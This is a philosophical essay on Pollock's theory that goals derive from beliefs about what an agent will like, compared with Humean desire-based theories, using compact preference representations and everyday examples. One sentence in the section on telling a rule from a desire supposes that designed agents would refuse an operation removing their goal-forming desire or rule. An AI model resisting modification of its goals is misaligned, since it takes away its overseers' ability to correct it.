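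He thought that 30 was unrealistically low and that people must care about at least 150 simple types. He gave the number of combinations for 150 types as 2^300, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The correct figure is 2^150, or about 1.4 × 10^45, which is well below the number of particles. It is still about 10^36 times Landauer's estimate, and no computer could hold that many entries. The conclusion therefore still holds at 150 types after the corrections, as long as the agent needs a separate entry for each combination.

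### Values that add

An agent that stored a number for every combination of 150 types would need 2^150 numbers. Pollock proposed that an agent should instead assume, until it learns otherwise, that a combination is worth the sum of what its parts are worth. It can then store 150 numbers and calculate the rest when it needs them.

A ranking of single items isn't enough to rank combinations of them. Suppose an agent ranks ice cream above a swim, and a swim above a pickle, and must choose between the ice cream and the other two together. If the three are worth 5, 3 and 1, the swim and the pickle add up to 4, and the agent should choose the ice cream. If the swim is worth 4.5 instead, they add up to 5.5, and the agent should choose the swim and the pickle. The ranking of the three items is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use it to make this choice.

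Some things spoil one another, and the agent has to store these cases separately. If ice cream is worth 5 and a pickle 1, the default value of having both is 6. Suppose the agent discovers that a pickle followed immediately by ice cream is worth only 2. It stores that value for the sequence, overriding the sum. Anything unrelated still adds to the total, so if the agent also hears music worth 3, the whole episode is worth 5.

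Stored entries can also overlap. Let B be a picnic, worth 4. A picnic with friends (A and B) is worth 7, and a picnic by the river (B and C) is worth 6. To find the value of a picnic with friends by the river, the agent can't simply add 7 and 6, because both figures include the picnic. It has to subtract the picnic once:

V(A and B and C) = V(A and B) + V(B and C) − V(B) = 7 + 6 − 4 = 9

The friends add 3 to the value of the picnic and the river adds 2, so together they add 5. If the friends turn out to fear water, the agent can store a lower value for a picnic with the friends by the river.

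The general rule uses the most specific stored entries that fit a situation S. Call them S₁, S₂ and so on, and write Sᵢ∩Sⱼ for whatever two entries have in common. Then

V(S) = Σ V(Sᵢ) − Σ V(Sᵢ∩Sⱼ) + Σ V(Sₕ∩Sᵢ∩Sⱼ) − …

Each sum includes every pair or triple once. The agent has to add back what the triples share because subtracting for the pairs may have removed it too many times.

An agent could use these lookup rules to store any pattern of values if it recorded enough exceptions, but they save memory only when a few entries predict the rest. Exceptions can still be quite common. If each of the 11,175 pairs among 150 types had a special value, the agent would need 11,325 entries, one for each type and pair, which is far fewer than the roughly 10^45 possible combinations. The method would fail only if many things interacted at once in ways that smaller combinations didn't predict.

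Pollock thought continuous quantities made the case against rankings even stronger. An ice cream cone on the moon is worth much less than one in the hand, and there are infinitely many places in between. An agent can't list them all in order, but it can store a formula that gives the value of the cone at each distance.

### Why values should add

Pollock expects values to add because of how people reason about causes, including the causes of their own liking. People normally assume that one thing doesn't affect another unless they have reason to think it does. They also assume that a cause will keep working when circumstances change slightly. A woman who knows that ice cream pleases her doesn't have to check whether it will please her on a Thursday. If music pleases her too, she can expect each to keep pleasing her when she has both.

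He compared this to measuring area. When two rugs overlap, the floor they cover is the sum of their areas minus the overlap. He suggested that values belong to sets of causal processes in the same way, so an agent should count a process once even if two features of the situation set it off. The pickle is an exception because it stops the ice cream from having its usual effect. The method also works for expected values, because the expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values.

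Adding up the values of the parts is a reasonable starting assumption, but it can be badly wrong when the agent has had enough of something. Someone who valued an ice cream at 5 and had never eaten two in a row would expect ten of them to be worth 50. The tenth is worth less because the person is full, even if nothing interferes with it the way a pickle would. An agent can learn to make the value of each helping depend on how many came before, but until then it will overestimate the total.

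Pollock noticed another weakness in the database. A combination may have no entry because the sum is known to be right or because the agent has never found out whether it is. The calculation returns the same number in both cases. Pollock thought the agent was entitled to rely on that number either way, since it could always correct it later. But knowing which case applied would help an agent decide whether to try the tenth ice cream.

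### Compact rankings

Pollock allowed an agent to use rules to shorten a table of numbers, but he treated a ranking as a list with few ways to shorten it. Computer scientists have found rules that shorten rankings too. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes conditional preference networks. For each feature of an outcome, a person states which other features affect her preference about it. She then ranks the options for that feature for each combination of those other features, with everything else equal.

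In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. He prefers white wine with the fish soup and red wine with the vegetable soup. These three statements are enough to rank all four dinners from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. When outcomes have more features, the number of statements needed can be far smaller than the number of outcomes. If an outcome has 150 yes-or-no features, and the preference about each depends on at most two others, a person needs at most 600 statements to describe her preferences over 2^150 outcomes.

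But these statements often leave two outcomes unranked. In another of the examples, a person choosing evening dress prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. If only one of the two garments can be black, the network doesn't determine which it should be. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, separate preferences about two features don't settle how to trade one against the other, but under stronger assumptions a person can settle it by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights.

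A lexicographic ranking settles such cases without weights. It orders outcomes as a dictionary orders words, by looking at the most important feature first and going on to the next only to break a tie. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) describes a version in which the order of importance can change with the features already considered, and the ranking is always complete. An agent could easily store a fixed order of importance and one preference for each of 150 yes-or-no features, which would be enough to rank all 2^150 combinations.

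With lexicographic preferences, several small advantages can never outweigh a big one. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) gives the example of someone who would rather go now than wait, whatever the other features of the choice. This person would leave immediately on a terrible journey rather than wait five minutes for a good one. Some choices may work this way, but choosing between ice cream and a swim usually doesn't.

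A compact ranking can also be slow to use. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), an agent can find the best outcome in a conditional preference network in time proportional to the network's size, as long as the features don't depend on one another in a circle. But checking whether one given outcome beats another is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that with circular dependencies the comparison belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be harder still. Their proof turns planning problems into questions about preferences. In the worst case, then, an agent that consulted its preferences to choose between two plans would find comparing them as hard as planning.

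Lexicographic rankings are easier to handle. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) gives a method for drawing conclusions from preference statements, assuming the underlying ranking is lexicographic. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

Pollock was therefore wrong to call it impossible to base values on a ranking, since an agent could do so if it left some comparisons open or gave up trade-offs. But most agents have to trade a little of one thing for more of another, and they also take risks. Boutilier and colleagues explicitly set risk aside. Pollock's agent has to multiply values by probabilities, which makes no sense for ranks. Someone might devise a short rule for ranking gambles too, but if it satisfied Ramsey's and Savage's axioms, it would already determine a cardinal measure, so the agent would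 in effect have numerical values.

### Desires, preferences and beliefs

An agent that stores quantities still has to attach them to something. In *Preferences vs. Desires*, Schulz (2015) asks whether the states that motivate us are fundamentally like desires, which concern one thing, or like preferences, which compare two. A person can want ice cream without comparing it to anything, but she can only prefer it to something else. Schulz argues that efficiency doesn't settle which kind is basic.

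Pollock's calculation favours quantities over bare ranks, but comparisons can have sizes too. One agent might store that ice cream is worth 5 and a swim is worth 3. Another might store that having ice cream beats going without by 5, and that having a swim beats going without by 3. The second agent stores only comparisons, yet it needs no more memory than the first and can add its numbers just as easily.

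For much the same reason, the calculation doesn't favor value beliefs over desires. The 5 could record how much an agent expects to like ice cream or how strongly the agent wants it. A Humean could build an agent with desires whose strengths add up, with a special entry for ice cream after a pickle, and it would save as much memory as Pollock's agent. To show that the numbers should come from expected liking, Pollock needs his separate argument about learned concepts.

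### Quantities without numbers

People don't find numbers when they examine their feelings. Someone who has just enjoyed a walk can't tell whether she liked it to degree 4 or degree 7. This is an obvious objection to Pollock's theory, which requires agents to know how much they like their situation and to do arithmetic with that number. An engineer could easily give an artificial agent access to such a number, but people are our best example of general-purpose agents, so a theory that doesn't fit them can hardly describe the only way to build one.

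Pollock replied that people can represent a quantity without using a number. They can see whether one line is much longer or only slightly longer than another without assigning either a length in inches. They can often also see that one line is twice as long as another, or as long as two others put together. He called these non-numerical representations "analogue representations", and held that the mind has operations on them that correspond to addition.

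Numbers come later, when people compare lengths with a standard. A person who judges by eye that a shelf is a foot and a half long is comparing it with a ruler she remembers. Using a ruler depends on the earlier ability, because nobody can use one without knowing that it stays the same length when it moves. Pollock pointed out that a ruler made of silly putty would be useless, and that checking each ruler with another ruler would never end.

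People can perform complicated operations of this kind. Pollock imagined drawing three irregular shapes on a blackboard and asking someone to draw a fourth whose area is the average of the three. Most people could do this approximately without much trouble, though it would be extremely difficult to do by measuring. He thought people estimate expected value in a similar way, by imagining how a plan might turn out and noticing how much they would like each result. Then they "mush them all together", giving more weight to the likelier results. He attributed this last step to a quick, inflexible module, similar to the one that predicts the path of a baseball.

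The comparison with length answers the objection that agents need numbers to use a cardinal measure, but it is weaker evidence that people have a cardinal measure of liking. Pollock argues that they do because they can tell whether they like one thing a lot better than another or only a little better. He points out that this requires more than a ranking, since they are comparing the sizes of two differences. But his theory also requires sums and a real zero, and it is not so clear that people can judge one evening to be twice as enjoyable as another, or as enjoyable as two others put together. People can check such judgments about length by laying lines end to end, but they can't do that with evenings. The comparison with length can't show whether brains add up values, which has to be tested by experiment.

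Pollock hoped that someone would find a way to measure liking in numbers, perhaps by using preferences between gambles, as Ramsey had suggested. Unlike in economics, preferences would then serve to measure values that the agent already had, as rulers measure lengths that people can already judge by eye. He admitted that the details remained to be worked out.

### When explicit desires are worth having

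Some animals may not need stored values. Kim Sterelny, a philosopher who writes about the evolution of minds, gives the example of the cockroach, which runs away when hair cells on its head respond to a gust of air. As Spurrett recounts, this works because enough of those gusts come from predators. The cockroach doesn't have to want to survive, or even represent survival.

In *The benefits of rule following* (2013), Schulz asks when evolution should produce creatures that act on desires and not only on drives. Drives are behavioural reflexes, while desires are explicit representations of what the creature ought to do. Pollock's optative dispositions fall between the two, since they give the agent a goal but leave it to find the means. Schulz thinks that Sterelny's answer doesn't make the relative costs and benefits of drives and desires clear enough.

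He proposes instead that a creature with desires has less to memorise. A creature that relies on reflexes must store a connection between each state of the world that matters to it and the right response. Suppose a bird can detect ten yes-or-no facts about its surroundings, such as whether a hawk is near or whether the berries are ripe. These facts combine into 1,024 possible situations, so a bird with a separate reflex for each would need 1,024 connections. A bird that could follow the rule "go wherever there is most to eat and no hawk" would need to store only that rule, but it would have to work out what to do each time.

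Schulz concludes that this saving "can (though need not) be adaptive". Working out what to do takes time, which a cockroach under attack doesn't have. The saving is also small if a few reflexes cover nearly everything that matters. A reflex that responds to hawks and ignores the other nine facts covers 512 of the bird's situations with a single connection. The case for explicit desires is therefore strongest when the right response depends on many facts and the creature has time to think.

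Spurrett also points out that even an animal with a good response to everything can't carry out all its responses at once. He imagines a creature built like a Swiss Army knife, with a separate appendage for every activity, such as drinking, feeding or scratching its head. Real animals have to use the same body parts for several activities, so they need some way of choosing between them. The benefits and drawbacks of each option also come in many forms, including water, food, rest and danger. Spurrett argues that an animal could choose efficiently if its preferences put all of these on one scale and changed with its needs, so that drinking ranked higher when the animal was dehydrated.

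The preferences Spurrett describes are closer to Pollock's stored numbers than to an economist's list, because they approximate expected values. But he argues that they could have evolved before anything like a belief. He points out that "model-free" learning programs can learn the value of each action in each state by trial and error, without representing what the actions lead to. He admits that this is less impressive than it sounds, because programmers often do much of the perceiving for these programs. A chess program, for instance, receives the positions of the pieces and doesn't have to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking. Even so, his argument makes it plausible that an animal could store and compare values without any beliefs about what is good or what it will like.

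Neither account explains why value beliefs in particular would evolve, since Schulz's desires can be built in and Spurrett's preferences can come from trial and error. But Schulz's reasoning suggests when value beliefs might be useful. Just as one desire can replace many reflexes, the single rule "pursue what you expect to like" could replace many separate desires, including desires for things that the agent's ancestors never encountered. The agent would have to learn what causes its likings, though, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. An animal that eats the same few foods and runs from the same predators as its grandparents could avoid that learning by inheriting its desires.

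## Everyday cases and the Humean reply

People, unlike animals, can tell us what they want and what they expect to enjoy, so philosophers often test theories of motivation on short stories about ordinary people. One believable story is enough to show that one state of mind can occur without another, for example that someone can want a thing without expecting to like it. It can't show how common this is or what causes it. Philosophers often add that the person in the story is irrational, but that is a judgment about how people ought to think, and it needs its own defence.

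### The traveller, the craving and the skier

In Pollock's example, the traveller eventually goes abroad and hates it. She finds the flights tedious, dislikes the food and feels frightened among strangers whose language she doesn't speak. Her desire to travel soon disappears, and Pollock thinks we would call her irrational if it didn't.

She had made two kinds of mistake. When she imagined travelling, she forgot some of the likely results, such as cramped seats and jet lag. She also thought about the food but misjudged whether she would like it. The first mistake is easy for anyone to explain, because she wanted travel for what it would bring and had false beliefs about what that was. Pollock thought the second was harder to explain, because she may have wanted to taste the food for its own sake, and yet that desire was open to correction too. He concluded that evaluation can't start from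 desires.

The story is weaker evidence for the influence of beliefs than it looks, because the traveller had a bad time as well as learning something. A dog that has had a bad time at the vet's will resist going back, presumably without any belief about how much it would enjoy the visit. Suppose instead that the traveller stays at home, and a doctor tells her that an inner-ear condition will make her sick on every plane, train and boat. If her longing to travel fades, a belief must have contributed, since she has had no bad experience. People do lose interest in things this way, as when they read a restaurant's reviews and decide to eat elsewhere.

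In another version of the story, the woman travels for years without enjoying it and without noticing that she doesn't. If someone asks whether she likes foreign travel, she says she does. Pollock thinks she is right in one sense, because she has a standing attitude of liking travel (a feature-liking), and wrong in another, because travelling does not tend to make her enjoy herself. This version shows that people can be mistaken about their own enjoyment, but her attitude could still be a belief, since she may also falsely believe that she enjoys travelling.

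Some desires persist after we discover that they are mistaken. Pollock describes someone who smells a dish full of garlic and feels an overwhelming desire to eat it, though he knows that it won't taste as good as he imagines and that he will regret it when it upsets his stomach. This example isn't as clear as Pollock needs, because the man may correctly believe that he will enjoy the meal for ten minutes. A better example, which most people will recognise, is a man who reaches for another handful of stale peanuts, knowing from the last handful that he won't enjoy it. Researchers have also studied wanting without liking in the laboratory.

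Pollock used such cravings to argue against a theory of value that goes back to Henry Sidgwick, on which a thing is valuable to a person if he would desire it knowing all the relevant facts. The man in the peanut example knows these facts and still wants the peanuts, so what he should want can differ from what he would want if fully informed.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can want a thing and see nothing good in it. Elijah Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, imagines a man who says he desires something but expects only disappointment and regret from it. Millgram thinks we would find it hard to keep saying that the man desires it. Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable. Millgram allows that someone can want a thing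 in one respect and judge it undesirable overall, so perhaps the peanut-eater sees some good in the salt. But the peanut-eater sees very little good in it and feels a strong urge, which is enough to show that the urge is not simply his belief.

Pollock offered himself as an example of the opposite problem. He knew that he always enjoyed skiing when he went, but knowing this did not make him want to go. He thought it should have, and called this a mark of irrationality.

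Whether he was being irrational depends on more than the skiing. Someone can enjoy every run and still reasonably stay at home because of the drive, the cold and the price of a lift pass. His lack of interest is odd only if he expects to like the whole outing better than whatever he would do instead. But many people have lacked interest in something they expected to like better, if not skiing then exercise or parties.

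Tom Christiano pointed out to Pollock that people who lack a desire to do something can sometimes use a different desire to get themselves to do it. A skier who doesn't want to ski may still accept a friend's invitation because he knows that he won't want to let the friend down, that this will get him onto the slopes, and that he will enjoy himself once there. His belief that he will enjoy himself then seems to have helped move him to accept, even though it never made him want to ski. A Humean can answer that he must have had some desire to enjoy himself, strong enough to make him accept an invitation but too weak to make him organise a trip.

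The peanut-eater has a desire without the matching value belief, and the skier has a value belief without the matching desire. These cases are good evidence that desires and value beliefs are separate states in human beings, though the traveller shows that the two are connected. Pollock drew both conclusions. He denied that desires are beliefs about what we will like, but thought they play much the same role and that we criticise them on the same grounds.

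But the fact that we criticise desires doesn't tell us whether Hume was right. Smith points out in *Reason and Desire* that both sides of the dispute accept that norms of rationality govern our desires, much as other norms govern our beliefs. A Humean can criticise the traveller who keeps booking flights, as long as the criticism appeals to something else she wants.

### Sinhababu's two theses

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Neil Sinhababu (2009) defends the Humean view as two theses. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and no other state of mind. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among its premises.

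Pollock could accept most of the thesis about action, because in his model a value belief can produce a desire, which then moves the agent. The thesis about reasoning rules out people forming desires this way. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, explains why a Humean needs that thesis. Michael Smith agrees that every action comes from a desire and a belief, but he also thinks a person can come to want something because she believes she would want it if she were fully rational, without reasoning from any desire she already has. Sinhababu objects that if people could do this, reason could "raise an army of new desires" to oppose the old ones, and it would no longer be the slave of the passions.

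His thesis applies only to reasoning, so it allows desires to change in other ways. A bad oyster can put someone off oysters without any reasoning on her part. The traveller's bad trip could have changed her desires in the same way, which is another reason to prefer the version in which she hears from a doctor.

A Humean can explain that version by the traveller's standing desire to enjoy herself. She believes she would enjoy travelling, so she wants to travel as a means. When the doctor corrects her belief, she no longer sees travel as a means to anything she wants, so she stops wanting it. Her desire to enjoy herself stays the same throughout. Sinhababu counts a belief about what an end would consist in as a belief about means, so the explanation also covers eating a good meal, which seems more like a part of the enjoyment than a means to it.

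The explanation also works for partial changes of mind. On his account, a person is more motivated to act the stronger her desire is and the more likely she thinks the action is to satisfy it. If the doctor says only that she will probably be sick, she should want to go less, but she may still go if she has nothing better to do.

Sinhababu thinks desires do more than motivate us. We feel pleasure when we become more confident of getting what we want, or when we imagine it vividly, and displeasure when it seems less likely. Desires also direct attention, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie before the grain of the table. Vivid images of what we want also make us want it more.

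This last effect gives Humeans a good explanation of cravings. The smell of garlic is a vivid reminder of the food, whereas the stomach ache is still hours away and hard to imagine. The desire to eat therefore becomes stronger than the desire to avoid the pain, even though the man's beliefs about eating and the pain have not changed.

It may explain the skier too. Sinhababu retells Hume's story of Themistocles, who had a secret plan to make Athens supreme at sea by burning the other Greeks' ships in a nearby port. The Athenians let him explain it only to Aristides, whom they trusted. Aristides reported that the plan would be very advantageous and very unjust, and they voted unanimously against it. Hume thought the vote showed no great love of justice, because the Athenians had heard only the general word "advantage" and might have voted differently if they had pictured the burning ships.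 The skier may likewise know that he enjoys skiing only as a fact about himself, without picturing the snow. If so, a good film of people skiing should make him want to go.

Pollock could expect the same result, because on his account people judge plans by imagining them, and someone who never imagines skiing might never feel its attraction. The film is therefore a poor test between the two theories. But the skier's case shows that Humeans can't assume that a standing desire for enjoyment automatically produces a desire for every known means to it. They can still call him irrational for not wanting the means to something he wants. This fits instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't.

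Sinhababu's main argument is that pairs of desires and beliefs explain everything his opponents explain with additional kinds of motivation. In *Précis of Humean Nature*, a summary of his later book *Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2018) also defends the view as the best explanation of how people act, think and feel. He has to argue for it because, as the book's reviewer writes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the days when it was the "standard" theory are long gone.

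A theory with fewer kinds of motivation is better, other things being equal. But a Humean who adds a new desire for each difficult case loses this advantage. The explanation of the traveller mostly avoids this objection, since most people would agree that she wants to enjoy herself.

Sinhababu also limits his claim to human beings and doesn't think the Humean theory is a necessary truth. He and Pollock therefore disagree about how people reason, but Sinhababu's view gives no reason to doubt that someone could build an agent that derives its goals from value beliefs.

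### Voting for the less likable candidate

The traveller's value belief and her desires agree, at least until she learns better. *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999) describes a case in which they seem to conflict. Your university department has to choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and cooperative, and Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, if Meane got the job. An opponent of Hume will say that your belief about what is good has moved you against your desire.

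Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others are cold. You feel enthusiasm about having Neiss as a colleague, and none about hiring the best candidate. But you still want to hire the best candidate, and no Humean ever claimed that only warm desires can move people.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a missing feeling that a desire is missing. But if a desire needn't involve any feeling, it is hard to say what other than your vote shows that you had one. A Humean who infers an unfelt desire from every unenthusiastic action is no longer making predictions.

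Sinhababu can reply by distinguishing positive desires from aversions. Satisfying a positive desire brings delight, while satisfying an aversion brings relief, and the threat of not satisfying it brings anxiety. A reluctant voter may have an aversion to hiring the worse philosopher. If so, he should feel uneasy when he imagines voting for Neiss, and relieved once he has done the right thing. If he would feel nothing in either case, he lacks one of the marks that Sinhababu says desires have, which strengthens the case that a belief can move people by itself.

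On Fehige's theory, desires are roughly pleasant or unpleasant thoughts, so a completely cold desire would not be a desire. He allows for some cool ones by suggesting that we ask how a person would feel in a calm hour with no distractions, and whether one thought would make her happier than its opposite, even if neither made her happy. The voter could dread Meane's arrival but find the thought of an unfair appointment worse, in which case he would count as desiring to hire Meane.

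Lewis's example is as awkward for Pollock as for Hume. The voter believes that hiring Meane would be good, but he presumably doesn't expect to like it. In Pollock's theory, a belief about goodness unconnected to expected liking gives an agent no goals, so the vote is rational only if the voter expects to like his situation even less after voting unfairly. That may be true of conscientious people. If it isn't true of this voter, Pollock must either call the vote irrational or admit another source of goals. Lewis also gave a mathematical argument against treating desires as beliefs about goodness. Hájek and Pettit explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that this argument was directed at one way of formulating that idea in decision theory.

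### Desires in the background

The voter thought about the candidates' work, and probably not about his own desires. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that people usually deliberate this way, and that this is no evidence against Hume. They distinguished desires in the foreground of a decision from desires in the background. A desire is in the foreground if the person believes she has it and treats the fact that an option would satisfy it as a reason to choose that option. It is in the background if it helps produce her decision, whether or not she thinks about it.

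For example, a woman sees a man struggling to get a pram up some stairs, notices that the stairs are steep, and takes the other end. If asked why she helped, she would mention the stairs. She didn't reason that she had a desire to help and that carrying the pram would satisfy it. But she may still have wanted to help, and someone without that desire might have noticed the same stairs and walked on.

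A Humean therefore has to read "premise" broadly in Sinhababu's thesis about reasoning. The traveller's desire need not be a sentence that she considers, as long as it is one of the states from which her reasoning proceeds. She can then plan her trip by thinking only about Lisbon, and her desire to enjoy herself can still be what makes Lisbon attractive.

Background desires make the Humean view more believable but harder to test. Failing to find a desire in a person's conscious deliberation doesn't refute the view, so we need some other evidence that the desire is there.

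Millgram thinks Humeans often lack such evidence. He imagines a man who wants a blender, thinks about it, and decides to buy a food processor instead. Buying a food processor isn't a way of getting a blender, so an instrumentalist will say the man really wanted a glitzy kitchen appliance. But the man keeps thinking and decides to spend the money on expensive spices. Now the instrumentalist has to say the man really wanted something like excitement in the kitchen. Each further change of mind requires a more general desire, until the instrumentalist is left with a desire for happiness or pleasure.

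Millgram calls happiness a "dummy goal", because nobody can plan to achieve it without first deciding what it would consist of. A Humean can avoid part of this argument by attributing several ordinary desires to the man, such as wanting to eat well, to try new things and to save money. The blender, the food processor and the spices satisfy these desires to different degrees, and he can work out which is best by thinking about them. This explanation is more plausible than one that attributes to him a single desire for excitement in the kitchen.

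The Humean explanation of the traveller, however, relies on a very general desire to enjoy herself. This desire has more content than a desire for happiness, because enjoyment in Pollock's sense is a feeling that she can have more or less of, and she can learn from experience what produces it. But it could account for nearly any goal she might form after thinking about what she would like, which makes it look like a feature of how she reasons.

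### Does a value belief need a desire behind it?

Humeans often make a more direct objection. Suppose two people both believe that they would enjoy skiing, but only one of them wants to go. Since their beliefs are the same, something else must differ, and the obvious explanation is that one of them cares more about enjoyment. On this view, a value belief moves a person only if he already wants what is valuable. Without that desire, believing that he would enjoy skiing would motivate him no more than knowing the height of the mountain.

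Pollock's defenders can reply that an agent may go from the belief to the goal by following a rule. They can point out that ordinary reasoning often works in a similar way. A man who believes that the shop is closed on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday concludes that the shop is closed. He doesn't need the further belief that if those two things are true, then the shop is closed. If he did, he would also need a belief connecting all three to the conclusion, then another connecting all four, and he would never reach it. At some stage he has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise. Lewis Carroll made this point in a dialogue in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles to write down one more premise.

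If another man has the same two beliefs about the shop and sets off to buy bread anyway, he need not lack a belief. He may have failed to connect the two he has. The two skiers could differ in the same way, since the one who stays at home may have failed to take a step that a rational agent would take.

Humeans need at least one rule of this kind themselves. In their theory, someone who wants to enjoy herself and believes travel is the way to do it comes to want to travel. If this step required a further desire to take the means to her ends, she would need another desire to connect that one with the rest, and so on without end. So an agent must be able to form some desires without a further desire to take the step that produces them, and the principle that every practical step requires a desire behind it is false.

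Humeans can retreat to a narrower claim by distinguishing their rule from Pollock's. Their rule produces a desire from another desire and a belief, so motivation passes from the end to the means. Pollock's rule takes a belief and produces motivation where there was none before. The regress doesn't show that people follow Pollock's rule, but it does put the burden on Humeans to explain why people couldn't. An engineer could also program an artificial agent to follow it.

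We can still ask what makes Pollock's rule a good one. The rule about the shop is good because it never leads from true beliefs to a false conclusion. An engineer could build an agent that adopts a goal whenever it expects to dislike the result, and that agent would follow its rule just as faithfully. If we say that Pollock's rule is better because it leads the agent to situations it likes, a Humean will answer that this matters only to an agent that wants to like its situation. This is a serious objection to the claim that rationality requires the rule, but not to the claim that an agent could run on it, since the agent needs no opinion about why its rules are good.

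### Telling a rule from a desire

If a built-in rule could replace a built-in desire for enjoyment, we should be able to say how the two differ. Choices alone may not show the difference. An agent that wants enjoyment and an agent whose rule is to adopt whatever goals it expects to like will both go to Lisbon if they expect to like it and stay at home if they don't. Both will also refuse an operation that would remove the desire or the rule, the first because it would enjoy less of its life afterwards, and the second because it expects to like such a life less.

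An agent that desires enjoyment might differ from one that follows a rule about its beliefs when neither has any idea what it would like. The desire gives the first agent a reason to find out, whereas a rule that applies only to existing beliefs would not make the second agent look. But a designer can remove this difference by adding a rule that makes the second agent look, much as OSCAR's design includes a permanent interest in finding suitable goals.

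Sinhababu's marks of desire are more promising. He introduced them partly to answer the objection that the Humean theory is true only if "desire" means any state that can cause action together with a belief about means. If a standing desire for enjoyment has all the marks, better prospects of enjoyment should please a person and attract her attention, and vivid images of enjoyment should strengthen her motivation. A bare rule would have none of these effects. An engineer could write one into a program that feels nothing, attends to nothing in particular and is unaffected by vivid images.

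These marks are hard to use as a test in people, because we feel pleased when we learn that a meeting we expected to be dull will be fun. Sinhababu would predict this if we want enjoyment, and Pollock would predict it too, since in his theory good prospects make a person like her present situation more. The feelings would favour Sinhababu only if we could show that they come from a general desire for enjoyment and not from the expectation itself.

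An engineer can inspect the internals of an artificial agent. One program might have "enjoy myself" at the top of its list of goals and record every other goal as a means to it. Another might have no such entry, only a rule that adds a goal whenever the program expects to like something enough. The first program could examine its entry, weigh it against others and perhaps question it, but the second could do this with its rule only if it also had a description of its own rules.

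This is a real difference, but it doesn't help the Humean much. The desire Humeans attribute to the traveller usually stays in the background, and she doesn't examine, weigh or mention it. The more it stays there, the more it resembles a rule. If it came up in her thinking as one consideration among others, it would be easier to recognise as a desire, but then we should be able to find it in her deliberation.

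Much therefore depends on how we define "desire". If a desire is any state that disposes an agent to pursue something, then Pollock's agent desires to like its situation, because its rule disposes it to pursue what it expects to like. The Humean is right about that agent in this sense, but all its particular goals, from skiing to foreign travel, still depend on its value beliefs and change with them. If desires must also have the further features Sinhababu attributes to them, then someone could build an agent that had no desire for enjoyment and still got its goals from beliefs. Whether people are like that is a question for psychologists.

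Both views can accept even the claim that every rational agent would pursue what it expects to like. Some philosophers define the Humean view so that motivation has to start from desires that rationality doesn't require, but Sinhababu rejects this definition because he thinks a theory of what moves people shouldn't depend on which desires they ought to have. A Humean who agrees with him could accept that rationality requires everyone to want enjoyment. A fully rational skier would then want to go skiing, just as in Pollock's theory.

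### Learning from experience what matters

So far, the Humean has explained new goals as means to something the person already wanted. Millgram's examples are harder to explain this way, because the people in them seem to acquire new ends. One of them, Michelle, worked for a company that looked after plants in offices. When a tree lost almost all its leaves, she tried to save it because replacing it would be expensive. It recovered under her care, and, perhaps to her surprise, she found this thrilling. She concluded that she liked the challenge of reviving living things, and that her next job would involve caring for them.

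Another person, whom Millgram calls Pat, waited tables in New York while trying to become a dancer. She began each job with enthusiasm, came to hate it and got fired, sooner each time. She cried constantly and couldn't manage simple errands. It took her a long time to see that waitressing was making her miserable, while the things that were good for her were going well. She finally quit on the first day of a new job, before taking an order. She then went to work for an architect and danced in the evenings.

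Millgram thinks that Michelle and Pat reasoned from experience to conclusions about what to pursue or avoid, roughly as people reason by induction from particular observations to general beliefs. He compares pleasure to the conviction that comes with seeing something. If I open the refrigerator and see milk, I believe there is milk there without inferring it from anything else. He argues that pleasure is a similar judgment, also made without inference, that what I am experiencing is desirable. Like sight, pleasure can be mistaken, as it is for a drug addict.

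A Humean will say that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and learned a new way to get it. Millgram replies that she describes herself as wanting to tend trees, not to get pleasure by tending them. Pettit and Smith's distinction weakens this reply, because a desire for pleasure could operate in the background without appearing in her description.

Millgram has a better argument. People who inquire into something want the truth, and conviction is their guide to it. They usually end up with more convictions than they had before, but that doesn't show that conviction was their goal. Someone who wanted only convictions could spend his time with sincere-sounding people whom he knows he can't help believing. But once he saw what he was doing, he would find it hard to believe them. Millgram thinks pleasure is similar. If a person learns that her pleasure isn't responding to anything desirable, it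 starts to seem hollow, and she soon stops feeling it.

That is true of some pleasures, such as enjoying praise until one discovers that it was flattery, but it seems too strong as a general claim. People go on enjoying silly songs without believing that the songs have any merit, though Millgram could answer that they still find listening to them desirable. His comparison shows that a person can use her pleasure to choose her ends without making pleasure her end, but not that Michelle did so.

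One could test this by offering her a pill that gave her the same pleasure without any trees. If she wanted the trees only as a means to pleasure, she should be willing to take the pill and let the trees die. If she refused, she would seem to have a new end. Even then, a Humean could say, consistently with Sinhababu's thesis about reasoning, that the pleasant experience had caused her to care about trees without any reasoning, as a bad oyster causes disgust.

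The best evidence that Michelle reasoned is that she worked out what she had enjoyed about reviving one tree in one office. She could have concluded that she liked offices or pruning, but she concluded that she liked the challenge, and extended this to living things in general. Simple association might have attached her pleasure to anything present at the time. Her conclusion looks more like a hypothesis, which she could test in her next job and give up if it failed. But a Humean can accept this and say that the hypothesis was about what gives her pleasure.

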